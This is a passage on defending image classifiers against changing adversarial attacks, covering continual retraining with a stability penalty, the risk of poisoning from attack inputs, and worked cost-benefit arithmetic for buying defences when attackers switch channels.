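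Dai and colleagues reduced this forgetting by adding a training penalty that grows with how far an attack can move the model's output scores from their values on the unaltered picture. With this penalty, the first update lowered L2 accuracy only from 69.8 to 62.2 per cent. Mixing old attacks into the updates also helped. After three updates, the model had 34.9 per cent accuracy in the worst case, compared with 37.4 per cent for the model trained from scratch on the worst attack, and the whole sequence took 27 hours. On two other collections of pictures, training from scratch gave better results.

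The penalty also helped before any update. It raised the L2-trained model's accuracy under warping, which the model had not yet seen, from 2 to 48 per cent. That matters on the 30-day timeline, where the old model is in use for two thirds of the time. An update with the penalty brought accuracy under warping to 65 per cent, and one without it to 54, so the averages over the month are

with the penalty: (2/3) × 48 + (1/3) × 65 ≈ 54%

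without it: (2/3) × 2 + (1/3) × 54 ≈ 19%

Most of the difference comes from the days before the update.

In these experiments the defender knows exactly how the new attack works and can generate as many examples as training needs. A defender who sees only the altered inputs has a harder task. Dai and colleagues note in their 2024 position paper that such inputs arrive without correct labels or the original pictures, and perhaps in small numbers. An attacker who knows that the defender trains on these inputs can also poison the model by sending inputs chosen to damage it. Having a person check the examples would reduce that risk but slow the response.

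Updating a defence doesn't help if the attacker needs only one success and gets it before the update. An attacker can also prepare several channels in advance and switch to the next as soon as an update blocks the one in use, as armed forces do with wartime reserve modes. The defender then has only the protection that the old model gives against the new attack.

### When a tuned defence is still worth buying

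Some attackers never switch channels, and others take time to do so. A defence tuned to known signatures therefore still has value, even if its buyer expects capable attackers to get round it eventually.

Suppose 100 attacks a month reach a company, all on one channel, and each one that gets through does $10,000 of damage. A tuned defence stops 80 per cent of attacks on that channel. The people behind 40 of the monthly attacks can't switch, while those behind the other 60 do so after six months and then succeed every time. Over two years the defence stops

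40 × 0.8 × 24 + 60 × 0.8 × 6 = 768 + 288 = 1,056 attacks,

out of 2,400, and saves about $10.6 million. A seller who ignored switching would claim 1,920 attacks and $19.2 million. The defence is still a good purchase at $5 million, but not at $15 million.

The result depends on how many attackers can switch channels and how quickly. If only 10 of the 100 can't switch and the other 90 need one month, the defence stops 264 attacks, a quarter as many.

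The calculation also has to include what the attackers do next. If each attack through the new channel does 50 per cent more damage, the 60 attacks a month over the remaining 18 months add $5.4 million of harm, about half of what the defence saved. If the new channel instead reduces the attacker's range, accuracy or explosive weight, attacks become less frequent or less damaging. This benefit lasts as long as the defence keeps the old channel closed, as jammers do when they force drone crews to carry a spool of fibre-optic cable.

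Delaying attackers' switch to another channel can prevent more attacks than raising the defence's success rate, which is what buyers usually ask for. In the original example, raising the share of attacks stopped from 80 to 90 per cent would prevent another 132 attacks over the two years. Keeping the more able attackers from switching for another three months would prevent 144. A defender may be able to delay the switch by keeping the defence's limits secret, since attackers first have to find out what it doesn't cover. The delay helps even more if the defender uses it to prepare for the channel the attackers are likely to choose next.
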